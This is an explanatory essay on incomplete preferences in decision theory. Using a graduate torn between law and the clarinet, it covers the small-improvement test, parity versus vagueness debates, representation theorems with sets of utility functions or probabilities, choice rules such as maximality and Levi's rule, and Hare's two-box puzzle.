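# Incomplete Preferences: Whether They Are Rational, How They Settle, and What Loosely Specified Goals Do for Groups

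## What incomplete preferences are and how they differ from uncertainty

A graduate who could become either a lawyer or a clarinettist may study both careers at length, prefer neither, and still deny that they are equally good to her. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, call her preferences incomplete because she leaves at least one pair of options unranked. The philosopher Joseph Raz made the example famous in 1986, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* still introduces the subject with it. Economists mostly assume that people's preferences are complete.

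Her case raises the question of whether she is being irrational, and whether somebody could exploit her for it. It also raises the question of what settles the matter if she has no preference and becomes a lawyer anyway. It may be her own decision, the people around her or an accident of timing. A third question is whether groups gain or lose by leaving their goals loosely specified. People often work together under a goal that rules out some outcomes and leaves the choice among the rest open, as when the members of an orchestra agree to serve the musical life of their city without agreeing on what to play.

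### Preference, indifference and gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning one in which an agent, individual or collective, compares one thing with another. A claim about what the graduate prefers is therefore different from a claim about which career is better. Much of the philosophical writing on hard choices is about betterness, under the name "incommensurability", but betterness and preference have the same logic, so the definitions also apply to preferences.

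Weak preference is enough to define the other preference relations. Let L stand for the legal career and C for the career as a clarinettist. The graduate weakly prefers L to C, written L ≽ C, when she likes law at least as much as the clarinet. For any pair of options, weak preference may or may not hold in each direction, which gives four possible combinations.

| L ≽ C? | C ≽ L? | Relation | Symbol |
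|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for law | L ≻ C |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for the clarinet | C ≻ L |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference | L ∼ C |
| No | No | Preferential gap | L ∥ C |

Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, the agent prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent between them. Transitivity is the axiom that an agent who weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also weakly prefers X to Z.

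Both axioms belong to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers and equal for outcomes between which it is indifferent. The expected utility of a risky option is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, and according to the theory a rational agent ranks options by that average. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book defending the theory, Gustafsson (2022) derives it from completeness, transitivity and two further axioms about gambles. The theory does not allow preferential gaps, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. No single utility function can therefore represent the graduate's preferences, although a set of functions can.

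Gustafsson argues that a preference is a disposition to arrive at a ranking if one were to make the comparison. Completeness is then less demanding than it may sound, because it doesn't require anyone to have compared every possible pair of options. Similarly, a pocket calculator can add any pair of numbers typed into it without storing every sum. On this view, a diner who knows at once which of five dishes she wants has no gap in her preferences so long as she would rank the other four if the waiter asked. The graduate, by contrast, has made the comparison and has not arrived at a ranking.

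### The sweetening test

Indifference and a gap can sound alike in conversation, and their definitions do little to distinguish them because both relations are symmetrical. Gustafsson points out that if one took an agent who satisfies expected utility theory and relabelled every indifference as a gap, the new preferences would be practically equivalent to the old ones. The distinction therefore needs to make some difference to choice, and the usual candidate is how the agent responds to a small improvement, or sweetening, to one of the options.

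Suppose that the legal career pays 90,000 dollars a year and the musical career 50,000, and that the graduate prefers neither. The law firm then raises its offer by 1,000 dollars a year and changes nothing else. She likes money, so she strictly prefers the improved offer, L+, to the original, L. But when she compares L+ with the musical career, she still prefers neither.

This response is incompatible with indifference. Assume that she had been indifferent between L and C.

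1. Indifference gives L ≽ C, and the raise gives L+ ≽ L. By transitivity, L+ ≽ C.
2. Could she also weakly prefer C to L+? Then L ≽ C and C ≽ L+ would together give L ≽ L+, which contradicts her strict preference for the higher salary. So she does not.
3. From these two results it follows that L+ ≻ C: she must strictly prefer the improved legal career to the clarinet.

If she were indifferent between the two careers, both would have the same utility, say 10. The raise, however small, would lift law above 10, so she would prefer it to the other career. She has no such preference, so she is not indifferent. Since she did not prefer either career to begin with, she has a gap in her preferences between them.

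By the same reasoning, she also has a gap between L+ and C. If she liked the clarinet at least as much as the better-paid legal job, she would strictly prefer it to the worse-paid one, and she does not. Her gap therefore covers a range of salaries. The philosopher John Broome illustrates this by holding the musical career fixed and ordering versions of the legal career from worst to best. Suppose she would clearly rather play the clarinet if law paid less than 60,000 dollars, and clearly rather practise law if it paid more than 140,000. In between, she prefers neither. If she could only be indifferent, with no gaps in her preferences, that range would shrink to a single salary, because one dollar more or less would give her a preference.

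The sweetening therefore needs to be small. A raise of 60,000 dollars would take the legal career out of the zone, she would choose it, and an observer could not tell from her choice whether there had been a gap at 90,000. A gap could in principle be so narrow that any change would close it, but Gustafsson treats such a case as indifference for practical purposes.

The test is older than Raz's example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version for preferences in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa. Philosophers now call it the small improvement argument, a name Ruth Chang later gave it. They dispute what it proves, partly because it relies on transitivity. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* objects that it can persuade only those who already have an independent reason to trust transitivity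 more than completeness. The same example also raises the worry about exploitation. If the graduate exchanges L+ for C, and later C for L, because she does not prefer what she is giving up, she ends up with 1,000 dollars a year less than if she had kept L+.

### Missing facts, hidden preferences and absent ones

The test assumes that the graduate really prefers neither career. An observer can see only that she hesitates, and people hesitate for different reasons.

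She may hesitate because she lacks facts. Suppose a good life as a clarinettist depends on winning a seat in an orchestra, and her utilities are 100 for the seat, 60 for the legal career and 20 for getting by on private lessons. If she puts her chance of a seat at 60 percent, the musical career has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, and she prefers it to law. At 40 percent its expected utility is 52, and she prefers law. At 50 percent it is 60, and she is indifferent. Although she may be very unsure what will happen to her, her preferences between the careers are complete, because at every probability she either prefers one or is indifferent. She hesitates only because an audition might change her ranking, and the result would end her hesitation.

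Uncertainty can produce a gap if she cannot put even a rough probability on the seat, because she then has no definite average to compare with 60. This does not seem to be the main source of incompleteness in practice. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, found about as much incompleteness among people whose beliefs were certain, and attribute most of it to imprecise tastes.

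She may also have a settled preference without knowing it. Perhaps she would be miserable away from music, and her friends can all see this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences calls this kind of incompleteness uniquely resolvable, meaning that she already has a complete ranking and can discover it by observation, introspection or inference. Theorists commonly assume that an agent who has a preference knows she has it and is disposed to act on it. Peterson doubts this in *Indeterminate preferences*, and proposes describing such an agent by the probabilities she assigns to her own choices.

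The sweetening test can mislead when it relies on what people say, because people can have preferences they are unaware of. Suppose the graduate favours the clarinet by a margin worth 300 dollars a year but doesn't realise it. The raise of 1,000 dollars reverses her preference. Unaware of either preference, she says both times that she prefers neither option, so her answers look exactly like evidence of a gap.

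Or there may be nothing left to discover. She knows what each career would bring and has examined her own wishes. Her goal of a good working life rules out a job she would hate, but it does not settle the choice between law and music. Such a goal is underdetermined, meaning that it leaves some choices open even when the agent knows all the facts. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose during the Second World War between joining the Free French and staying at home with his mother. Intuitively, the choice would have been just as hard even with exact forecasts of how much he would contribute to the fighting and how much better off his mother would be if he stayed. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, similarly observe that asking friends or experts will not determine whether patriotic duties matter more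 than filial ones. Some philosophers disagree and attribute all such difficulty to ignorance, though Wang describes theirs as a minority position.

If the graduate's goal is underdetermined, more information will not end her hesitation. She can choose a career by tossing a coin, but the gap in her preferences will remain, and she may practice law for years without ever coming to prefer it to the clarinet. Or she can deliberate until she prefers one. Wang holds that people can often do this without learning anything new about their options, and that the result is a change in the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that an agent could resolve in several ways from gaps that she cannot resolve at all. It suggests that someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda may have a gap of the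 second kind.

These cases look much the same from outside. The graduate puts off the decision, leaning towards law on Monday and music on Thursday. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes recovering strict preference, indifference and indecision separately as a challenging task, even when no facts are missing. What ends the hesitation is more informative. If the audition result ends it, she lacked facts. If a month in a law office ends it, the cause is harder to interpret, because the month might have shown her a preference she already had or given her a new one, and she may not be able to tell which.

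### Incomplete and indeterminate preferences

The graduate's preferences could also be described as vague, or indeterminate. If her preferences are incomplete, it is false that she weakly prefers law and false that she weakly prefers the clarinet. If they are indeterminate, it is unsettled which of these statements is true, much as it can be unsettled whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Broome's chapter in *Value Incommensurability* analyses vagueness using sharpenings, the admissible ways of making a vague term precise, and counts a statement as definitely true only if it is true on all of them. On one sharpening of her preferences the graduate might switch from the clarinet to law at a salary of 80,000 dollars, and on another at 110,000. At 90,000 dollars it is therefore unsettled which career she prefers, but because each sharpening gives a complete ranking, it is definitely true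 that she either prefers one of them or is indifferent.

A raise of 1,000 dollars leaves the matter just as unsettled, so the sweetening test alone does not separate an indeterminate preference from a gap in preferences. The difference still has consequences. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson (2016) uses the same pair of careers to argue that the standard defence of transitivity, which relies on the threat of exploitation through a series of trades, fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences but succeeds if rationality requires complete preferences and merely allows them to be indeterminate.

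## Arguments from hard cases

Whether the graduate's preferences are incomplete or merely indeterminate therefore affects what rationality can demand of her. Philosophers have mostly approached the question by asking how the careers themselves compare. If neither career is better and they are not equally good, she seems to make no mistake in ranking neither above the other. If one is better, her lack of a preference looks like a failure to notice that.

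Sartre's student is the other standard case. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome treats it much as he treats the legal salaries. He keeps the option of staying with the student's mother fixed and orders versions of the journey to Britain from nearly hopeless to safe and useful. Staying is clearly better than the worst journeys and clearly worse than the best ones. Philosophers disagree about the journeys in between, and have read such cases in four ways.

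| Reading | Is one option better, or are they equally good? | Can they be compared? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | No | No |
| Parity | No | Yes, by a fourth relation |
| Vagueness | Yes, but it is unsettled which | Yes |
| Ignorance | Yes, but nobody can tell which | Yes |

### Incomparability or ignorance

Raz took the appearances at face value and concluded from the sweetening test that the careers are incomparable.

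The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of Raz's arguments, which does not depend on small improvements. Many married people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz held that being capable of companionship partly consists in refusing to rank it against money. He rejected the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because it would mean that anyone who took the money was acting against reason. Ruth Chang objects that, on Raz's account, incomparability would depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The argument also gives little support for incomparability in the graduate's case, because the graduate can be a good musician while believing that music and law have an exact rate of exchange.

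Donald Regan held instead that, of any two sufficiently well-specified things, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. On this view, the graduate cannot tell which is the case. This is somewhat plausible, because people are worst at comparing options that differ greatly in kind. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) replies with cases where ignorance is hard to believe. A drinker finds that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to her than a cup of jasmine tea. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She has tasted both drinks, and she is the authority on how they taste to her. When Jeff McMahan suggested that her memory of the coffee might fade before she got to the tea, Chang replaced the drinks with two dresses seen side by side.

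The value of a career is not a matter of taste in this sense, so Chang adds a philosophy department that must decide which of two candidates, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her writings. The committee reads the work closely, seeks opinions from around the world and concludes that neither has shown more. Its members think they have positive evidence for this conclusion and do not feel uncertain. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly. The point is easy to overrate, however, because careful judges would all miss the true differences if these were too fine for anyone to detect.

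Chang's more abstract reply does not rely on anyone's judgement of a particular pair. Chang assumes that, between very different careers, one extra dollar of salary can never turn the worse one into the better one. If a legal career starts out worse than the musical one and its salary rises a dollar at a time until it is better, then at some salary along the way it must be neither better nor worse. Otherwise a single dollar would have taken it from worse to better. The careers cannot be equally good at that salary either, because then fifty cents more would make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, and those two legal careers are only a dollar apart. The reasoning is valid, but Regan could deny the assumption about the dollar.

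### Parity and the chaining argument

Suppose neither career is better and they are not equally good. Raz infers that they cannot be compared. Chang thinks this inference overlooks a fourth relation, parity, which holds between options that differ in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of value. Her chaining argument for parity compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo.

1. Neither artist is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative.
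2. Imagine a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each differs from the one before only by being slightly worse in a single respect, and the last, Talentlessi, is very bad.
3. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is clearly more creative.
4. If two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.
5. Mozart is therefore comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the one above that, and so on up to Michelangelo.
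6. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although none of the three usual relations holds between them. Some fourth relation must hold.

Most of the criticism concerns step 4, and Chang concedes that this step has exceptions. Suppose that one state of affairs is better than another only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in one state, and 9 and 10 in the other, the states are incomparable under this rule. But if the first person's well-being in the second state rises from 9 to 10, the second state becomes better than the first. Chang therefore restricts step 4 to cases in which people can balance the relevant considerations against one another. This is a large exception for the theory of preference, because an agent who prefers an option only when each of several utility functions ranks it higher is following the same kind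 of rule.

Boot rejects step 4 altogether and sides with Raz. Henrik Andersson's *Parity and comparability* suggests that the step begs the question, because if every difference between two things consists of small differences in single respects, step 4 rules out almost all incomparability from the start. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, replies that she applies the step only to a limited class of cases, and can do little more than invite readers to consider Mozart and Michelangelo for themselves.

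Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the reasoning relies on vagueness, as in the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet repeating this eventually leaves a single grain. If the point where comparability ends is vague, each step along the line of sculptors will seem plausible even if the conclusion is false.

### Vagueness and the collapsing principle

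Broome thinks vagueness explains hard cases in general. His original argument, from 1997, uses his collapsing principle: if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. He meant it to hold for every comparative, such as "redder" or "larger".

Elson explains the argument with a pair of jobs in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, but it applies equally well to the graduate. Suppose that law and the clarinet are definitely incomparable over a range of legal salaries, and that the top of this range is blurred, so that at 139,000 dollars, say, it is unsettled whether law is better or the two are still incomparable. Either way, it is false that the clarinet is better. Since it is not false that law is better, the collapsing principle implies that law is better, which contradicts the supposition that this is unsettled. A range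 of definite incomparability must therefore begin and end at exact salaries. Broome and Elson both find that incredible and conclude that the whole range is vague.

The principle itself has not held up well against criticism. Erik Carlson imagined two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are evenly matched except that Alf has more rhetorical skill. If it is unsettled whether rhetorical skill counts towards being a good philosopher, then it is unsettled whether Alf is better than Beth, but false that Beth is better than Alf. The principle implies instead that Alf is definitely better. Broome replied that the principle rules out this kind of indefiniteness, but his reply assumes the principle Carlson was disputing.

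Elson's own counterexample is harder to resist. A traveller prefers large countries to others but does not care how large they are. China is large, Ireland is not, France is a borderline case, and the three are otherwise equally attractive. Ireland is definitely not better than France, so by the principle France is definitely better than Ireland, which can be true only if France is definitely large. But comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large. Broome now accepts that this refutes the principle as a universal truth, though he calls the example contrived and thinks the principle may hold in common cases. *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* defends the principle against most objections but finds that the debate ends in stalemate without a better argument for it. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) offers a formal model that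 allows for both vagueness and real incommensurability.

One can defend the vagueness reading without the principle. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues that this reading explains most of what is puzzling about hard cases. It also needs few extra assumptions, since words like "better" are vague anyway.

Chang's main objection to treating hard cases as vagueness is that people can settle borderline cases by stipulation, but not hard cases. If Herbert is borderline bald and Jack has to sort people into the bald and the not bald, he may as well toss a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other group, she and Jack don't really disagree. But if Jack says Mozart is the more creative and Jill denies it, they still have something to argue about. Defenders of vagueness have attributed this to unease about important decisions. Chang replies that the same is true when a teacher has to say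 which of two children's finger paintings is more beautiful. The objection shows that hard cases differ from baldness, although perhaps only because people can always argue about values.

Another of Broome's arguments concerns two choices on successive days. On Monday the student could leave by a fairly safe route, but he stays. By Tuesday that route has closed, and he leaves by a more dangerous one. He ends up with the dangerous journey when he could have had the safe one. If staying is definitely incomparable with both journeys, each choice was permissible and he may have done nothing wrong. If the comparison is vague, he definitely made a mistake, even if it is unsettled on which day. On any sharpening that makes the safe journey better than staying, the mistake was Monday's choice. On any other, staying was at least as good as the safe journey and therefore better than the dangerous one,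 so the mistake was Tuesday's choice.

Broome thinks this verdict is exactly right, but Chang disagrees because she thinks people facing hard choices may change direction in life even if they lose something by it. She argues that if reasons always ranked the options, people could only discover what they ought to do and would never decide it for themselves. Since two philosophers who have worked on such cases for decades have opposite intuitions about this one, I would not rely much on either intuition.

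### What an agent may do in a hard case

Whichever reading is correct, the graduate will end up doing something. Peterson describes her preferences by how likely she thinks she is to choose each option, so his "indeterminate preferences" are not defined by sharpenings. Suppose she thinks it 60 percent likely that she would choose law at 90,000 dollars and 61 percent likely at 91,000. These probabilities show a slight pull towards law that would be left out if we said only that her preferences have a gap.

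Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued against assigning probabilities to acts that one is still deliberating about. For example, if a friend offered the graduate good odds on her becoming a lawyer, the bet would give her a reason to become one, so her willingness to accept it would not measure what she had expected to do. Peterson discusses their arguments and proposes a decision rule for such choices. The probabilities alone only predict the graduate's choice and don't establish whether it is reasonable.

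The graduate could just take one of the careers. In 1977, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking, and contrasted it with choosing, where a preference for one option determines what one takes. They were describing cases of indifference, such as a shopper taking one of several identical tins of soup. The graduate's careers are not interchangeable, so picking one means losing something that the other would not replace. Still, as Broome points out, a rational agent can take an option without thinking it better. Buridan's ass, which died because it could not decide, was not rational enough to do this. *Beyond rationalism* sets out Raz's view that people are in this position most of the time. Typically, he thought, no option has the strongest reasons behind it, so an agent's reasons cannot fully explain what she does.

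Chang believes that the graduate can do more than pick. She can commit herself to some feature of a musical life, which gives her a new reason to choose music. If a law firm later makes her an offer that would once have been on a par with music, music may now be better, whereas picking music would have left the two on a par. Chang thinks she can also drift, which means choosing music for the reasons she already has, without committing herself to it.

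The commitment looks as arbitrary as a coin toss, because her existing reasons do not favour music and she cannot appeal to a reason that she has yet to create. Chang agrees that no reason guides the commitment, but denies that this is a defect. If reasons determined what the chooser committed to, the decision would not be hers. Committing to an option does not always make it reasonable, because she has this freedom only between options that are on a par. This seems to me a fair account of how a commitment differs from a coin toss once it is made, but it gives her no reason to commit to music rather than law.

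Commitments do not always settle later choices either. Broome notes that the values people create for themselves may be just as hard to weigh against other values, and that commitment does not protect people who drift. Anders Herlitz objects that theories with a second step of this kind violate a plausible condition on choice, roughly that an option worth choosing from a menu remains worth choosing when other options are removed. He thinks further conditions on the second step might repair the consequences.

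### What the cases can establish

All of this assumes that small improvements reveal incompleteness. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) work out exactly when they do, and show that two other kinds of small change can do so too. Suppose again that the graduate strictly prefers neither law (L) nor the clarinet (C) to the other. Each change below reveals a gap between L and C if, and only if, her preferences satisfy the condition beside it.

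| Change to L | Her response | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small improvement, L+ | She does not prefer L+ to C | If L+ ≻ L and L ∼ C, then L+ ≻ C |
| Small deterioration, L− | She does not prefer C to L− | If C ∼ L and L ≻ L−, then C ≻ L− |
| Neutral variant, L′ | She prefers L′ to C, or C to L′ | If L′ ∼ L and L ∼ C, then L′ ∼ C |

In their example of a neutral variant, a music lover has no strict preference between a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and the first of two Bob Dylan concerts. She likes the two concerts equally, but prefers the second to the opera because of one song. If her indifference is transitive, she cannot be indifferent between the opera and the first concert.

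A weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, is enough to show that there is a gap somewhere among the three options. It forbids any chain of weak preferences from one option to another when the agent strictly prefers the second to the first. The graduate could satisfy it while being indifferent between L and C, provided that she has a gap between L+ and C.

Without such a condition, her responses don't show whether her preferences are complete. She might prefer L+ to L and be indifferent between each of them and C. That ranking is complete and contains no cycle of strict preferences, though it is not transitive. L+ and C are both best choices, since she prefers nothing to either. But the ranking also allows her to trade L+ for C and then C for L, which leaves her worse off. Suzumura consistency rules out any cycle with at least one strict preference, including this one, so van Hees and colleagues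 make the surprising suggestion that these cases may threaten rational choice only if the ranking is complete. That holds only if she refuses to trade between options she cannot rank, because incomplete preferences otherwise allow the same trades.

Hard cases show that informed and careful people can decline to rank two options and stand by this on reflection. Anyone who thinks rationality requires completeness therefore needs an argument for it. Hard cases do not rule out such an argument.

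Even if the graduate knew that the two careers were on a par, it would not follow that she may rationally lack a preference between them. On Rabinowicz's analysis, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two options are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. She may then prefer law or the clarinet, but rationality might still require her to adopt one of the permitted rankings, for example because lacking a preference would make her worse off in some way. She cannot learn whether it would from intuitions about the careers.

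## Formal results on choosing without a complete ranking

One reason to ask the graduate for complete preferences is that no single utility function can represent incomplete ones, so she has no expected utility to maximise. Since the 1960s, however, economists have found that most of the theory still holds if a set of utility functions replaces the single one.

Suppose the graduate has two utility functions, the first giving more weight to prosperity and the second to music. The legal career, A, has utilities (10, 2), and the musical career, B, has (2, 10). Both functions give some weight to money, so a raise adds one unit to each utility and turns A into A+ = (11, 3). She weakly prefers one option to another if it does at least as well on both functions, and strictly prefers it if it also does better on at least one.

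| Pair | First function | Second function | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 11 > 10 | 3 > 2 | A+ ≻ A |
| A and B | 10 > 2 | 2 < 10 | A ∥ B |
| A+ and B | 11 > 2 | 3 < 10 | A+ ∥ B |

These are the answers she gave in the sweetening test. She could complete her preferences by averaging the two functions, with weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. Law is worth 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w, or 3 + 8w with the raise, and the clarinet is worth 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w. Law is therefore worth more than the clarinet if w is above 1/2, or above 7/16 with the raise.

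| Weight on the first function | Completion |
|---|---|
| Below 7/16 | B ≻ A+ ≻ A |
| 7/16 | B ∼ A+ ≻ A |
| Between 7/16 and 1/2 | A+ ≻ B ≻ A |
| 1/2 | A+ ≻ A ∼ B |
| Above 1/2 | A+ ≻ A ≻ B |

All five rankings keep A+ above A and differ only over the pairs she had left unranked. The weight must be strictly between 0 and 1. If the first function had no weight, for example, she would become indifferent between (11, 2) and (10, 2), although she strictly prefers (11, 2).

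### Sets of utility functions

Robert Aumann proved the first major result of this kind in 1962. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation* (Duarte, 2026) quotes him calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. He found it hard to accept even as an ideal. He kept transitivity, independence, and a mild continuity condition that rules out certain infinitely large differences in value. Independence means that mixing two gambles in the same proportion with a third does not change how they compare. For example, someone who prefers A+ to A also prefers a coin toss between A+ and B to a coin toss between A and B.

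Aumann showed from these assumptions that, for gambles over finitely many prizes, there is a utility function whose expected value is higher for whatever the agent strictly prefers and equal wherever she is indifferent. Her preferences therefore have at least one completion that satisfies expected utility theory. The average of the graduate's two functions is one such function. It assigns 7 to A+ and 6 to both A and B, and if she maximises it she will never pass over something she prefers. But nobody could recover her preferences from it, because it ranks A+ above B and she does not. As Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) point out in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Aumann proved that such functions exist but did not characterise the preferences.

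A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences over gambles. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) assume that the possible prizes form a compact metric space, such as any finite list of prizes or all sums of money from zero to a million dollars. If an agent's preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, there is a set of utility functions such that the agent weakly prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set. Conversely, any preferences that such a set represents satisfy those axioms.

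The set is unique only in a limited sense. Doubling the graduate's first function would leave the preferences the same. So would adding the average of the two functions as a third, because an option that does at least as well on both also does at least as well on their average. It would therefore be a mistake to read the two functions as two distinct outlooks she really has.

### Imprecise probabilities and inertia

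Truman Bewley's model, which circulated in 1986 and appeared in print in 2002, traces gaps to beliefs instead of tastes. Suppose that the graduate has a single utility function, and that the government is about to expand either the courts or the funding of orchestras. Law is worth 10 to her if the courts expand and 2 if the orchestras do, while the clarinet is worth 2 and 10. She cannot settle on one probability that the courts will expand, but takes a whole set P of probabilities seriously. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, write Bewley's rule for two options f and g in a form equivalent to this one:

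f ≽ g if and only if E_p[u(f)] − E_p[u(g)] ≥ 0 for every p in P.

Here E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of f when the probability is p. The arithmetic is the same as before, with the probability in place of the weight. If P runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected utility of A+ rises from 6.2 to 7.8 while that of B falls from 6.8 to 5.2, so she has no preference between them. If P runs only from 0.45 to 0.55, A+ has the higher expected utility throughout, with the smallest margin, 6.6 to 6.4, at p = 0.45. She still has a gap between A and B, but the raise is now enough to make her prefer A+ to B. The amount of sweetening needed to close a gap therefore depends on how imprecise her beliefs are.

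Bewley assumes finitely many possible states of the world. He also assumes that the graduate could rank the careers if she knew what the government would do. The theorem therefore covers gaps in preferences that come from beliefs, but not the kind she had originally.

To predict behaviour, Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, which does not follow from the theorem. Under inertia, people keep to their present plan unless they strictly prefer an alternative. The graduate turns down the improved legal job if she is already a clarinettist, and turns down the orchestra if she already has that legal job. Two people with identical preferences may spend their lives in different careers because they started in different jobs.

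One could also reverse the rule and let her weakly prefer an option whenever at least one probability in the set favours it. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied such preferences in 2011 and called them justifiable. With probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, she would weakly prefer A to B and B to A+, but not A to A+. This ranking is complete but not transitive, like the one van Hees and colleagues used to show that the sweetening test can mislead. Nakamura and Yanagita study an intermediate rule, under which agents hold several sets of probabilities and weakly prefer an option if every probability in at least one set favours it. Such agents may violate both completeness and transitivity.

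### Rules for choosing

These theorems describe what the graduate prefers, but not what she may do where she has no preference. Under the most permissive rule, maximality, she may choose any option as long as she doesn't prefer another available option to it. Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, under which she may choose only an option that is best according to at least one admissible utility function. She could also follow a rule of inertia and keep what she has unless she prefers another available option.

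Maximality and Levi's rule permit the same choices among A, B and A+. They differ only when a compromise is available, such as C, a job in an orchestra's office with utilities (5, 5).

| Available options | Maximality | Levi's rule | Inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Either | Either | Whichever she has |
| A, A+ and B | A+ or B | A+ or B | B if she has B, otherwise A+ |
| A, B and C | Any of them | A or B | Whichever she has |

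No option beats C on both functions, so C is maximal. But C is worth 5 under every weighting, and the better of A and B is always worth at least 6, so C is never best.

Levi's rule also depends on which utility functions are admissible. If only the two original functions counted, she could not choose even a much better office job with utilities (7, 7), because law scores higher on the first function and the clarinet scores higher on the second. But on the equally weighted average of the two functions, the office job scores 7 and the others each score 6. Levi admits weighted averages, which seems right given the result of Dubra and colleagues. Adding the average leaves her preferences unchanged, so it should not change what she may choose.

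Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, finds another feature of the rule implausible. The graduate may choose C when the only alternative is A, or when the only alternative is B, but not when both are available. Levi could answer that when both are available, she can toss a coin between them. The toss has expected utilities of (6, 6), and she prefers that to C. More generally, an option from a finite menu is best on some weighting exactly when no lottery over the menu does better on both functions. This defence is good if it is reasonable for her to prefer the toss to C even though she prefers neither A nor B to C.

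### Completing a ranking to reach a decision

Gilboa and colleagues give each decision maker two rankings. A preference is "objective" if she could convince any reasonable person that it is right, given her own goals. It is "subjective" if nobody could convince her that it is wrong. Gilboa and colleagues allow the objective ranking to be incomplete but require the subjective one to be complete, because she will eventually have to decide.

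They compare the first to criminal law, where a court acquits unless the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the second to civil law, where the court must find for one side even on weaker grounds.

In their main theorem, the same set of probabilities generates both rankings. The objective ranking follows Bewley's rule. The subjective ranking compares options by their lowest expected utility across the set. With probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, that minimum is 5.2 for both A and B and 6.2 for A+. The graduate is therefore subjectively indifferent between the two careers, and any raise in one would make it the preferred choice.

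Two axioms link the rankings. Consistency requires that she never reverse an objective preference. Caution requires that she take a safe option over an uncertain one unless she can show that the uncertain one is at least as good. If she could have a post worth 5.5 whatever the government did, she would take it over law, even though law has an expected utility of 6 at even odds. Gilboa and colleagues admit that Caution is extreme. Someone who follows it with no information about probabilities would refuse a bet that pays well in every case but one and loses a little in that one.

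In this model, her subjective ranking is complete, but it also violates independence, another axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose she could let a coin decide between the two careers after the government had acted. The coin flip is worth 6 to her in either event, so she prefers it to B, which is worth 5.2. But she is indifferent between A and B, so by independence she should be indifferent between B and the coin flip, which is an equal mixture of A and B.

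She could avoid that drawback by dropping Caution, picking a single probability from the set and maximising expected utility. Gilboa and colleagues show that any completion satisfying Consistency and the usual axioms amounts to doing this. They regard Consistency as close to part of the definition of the two rankings, and Caution as only one example of how to complete them. Like Bewley, they assume that tastes are complete. They note that one could always redescribe a diner's indecision between steak and lobster as uncertainty about which would bring more well-being, but that this can be artificial when the diner knows both dishes well.

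### Hare's two boxes

Maximality and Levi's rule give clear guidance when the graduate knows what each option will bring. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) presents a puzzle in which she does not. Someone puts the contracts for the two careers into two closed boxes, one in each, and tosses a fair coin to decide which goes where. They then add one unit of each utility to the left box. The graduate sees the bonus go in, but not how the coin landed, and may take one box.

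| Coin | Left box | Right box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A+ = (11, 3) | B = (2, 10) |
| Tails | B+ = (3, 11) | A = (10, 2) |
| Expected utilities | (7, 7) | (6, 6) |

The left box is better on average on both functions. Yet whether the coin landed heads or tails, she has no preference between the boxes. May she take the right box?

Hare leans towards saying no. The bonus is a reason to take the left box, and she knows of no comparable reason to take the right one. Hare also compares the case with a simpler one, in which a single box holds either A or B and she may take it with or without the bonus. Obviously she should take the bonus. Both cases offer a choice between an even chance of A+ or B+ and an even chance of A or B. If only the chances of the outcomes matter, she must take the left box in the original case too.

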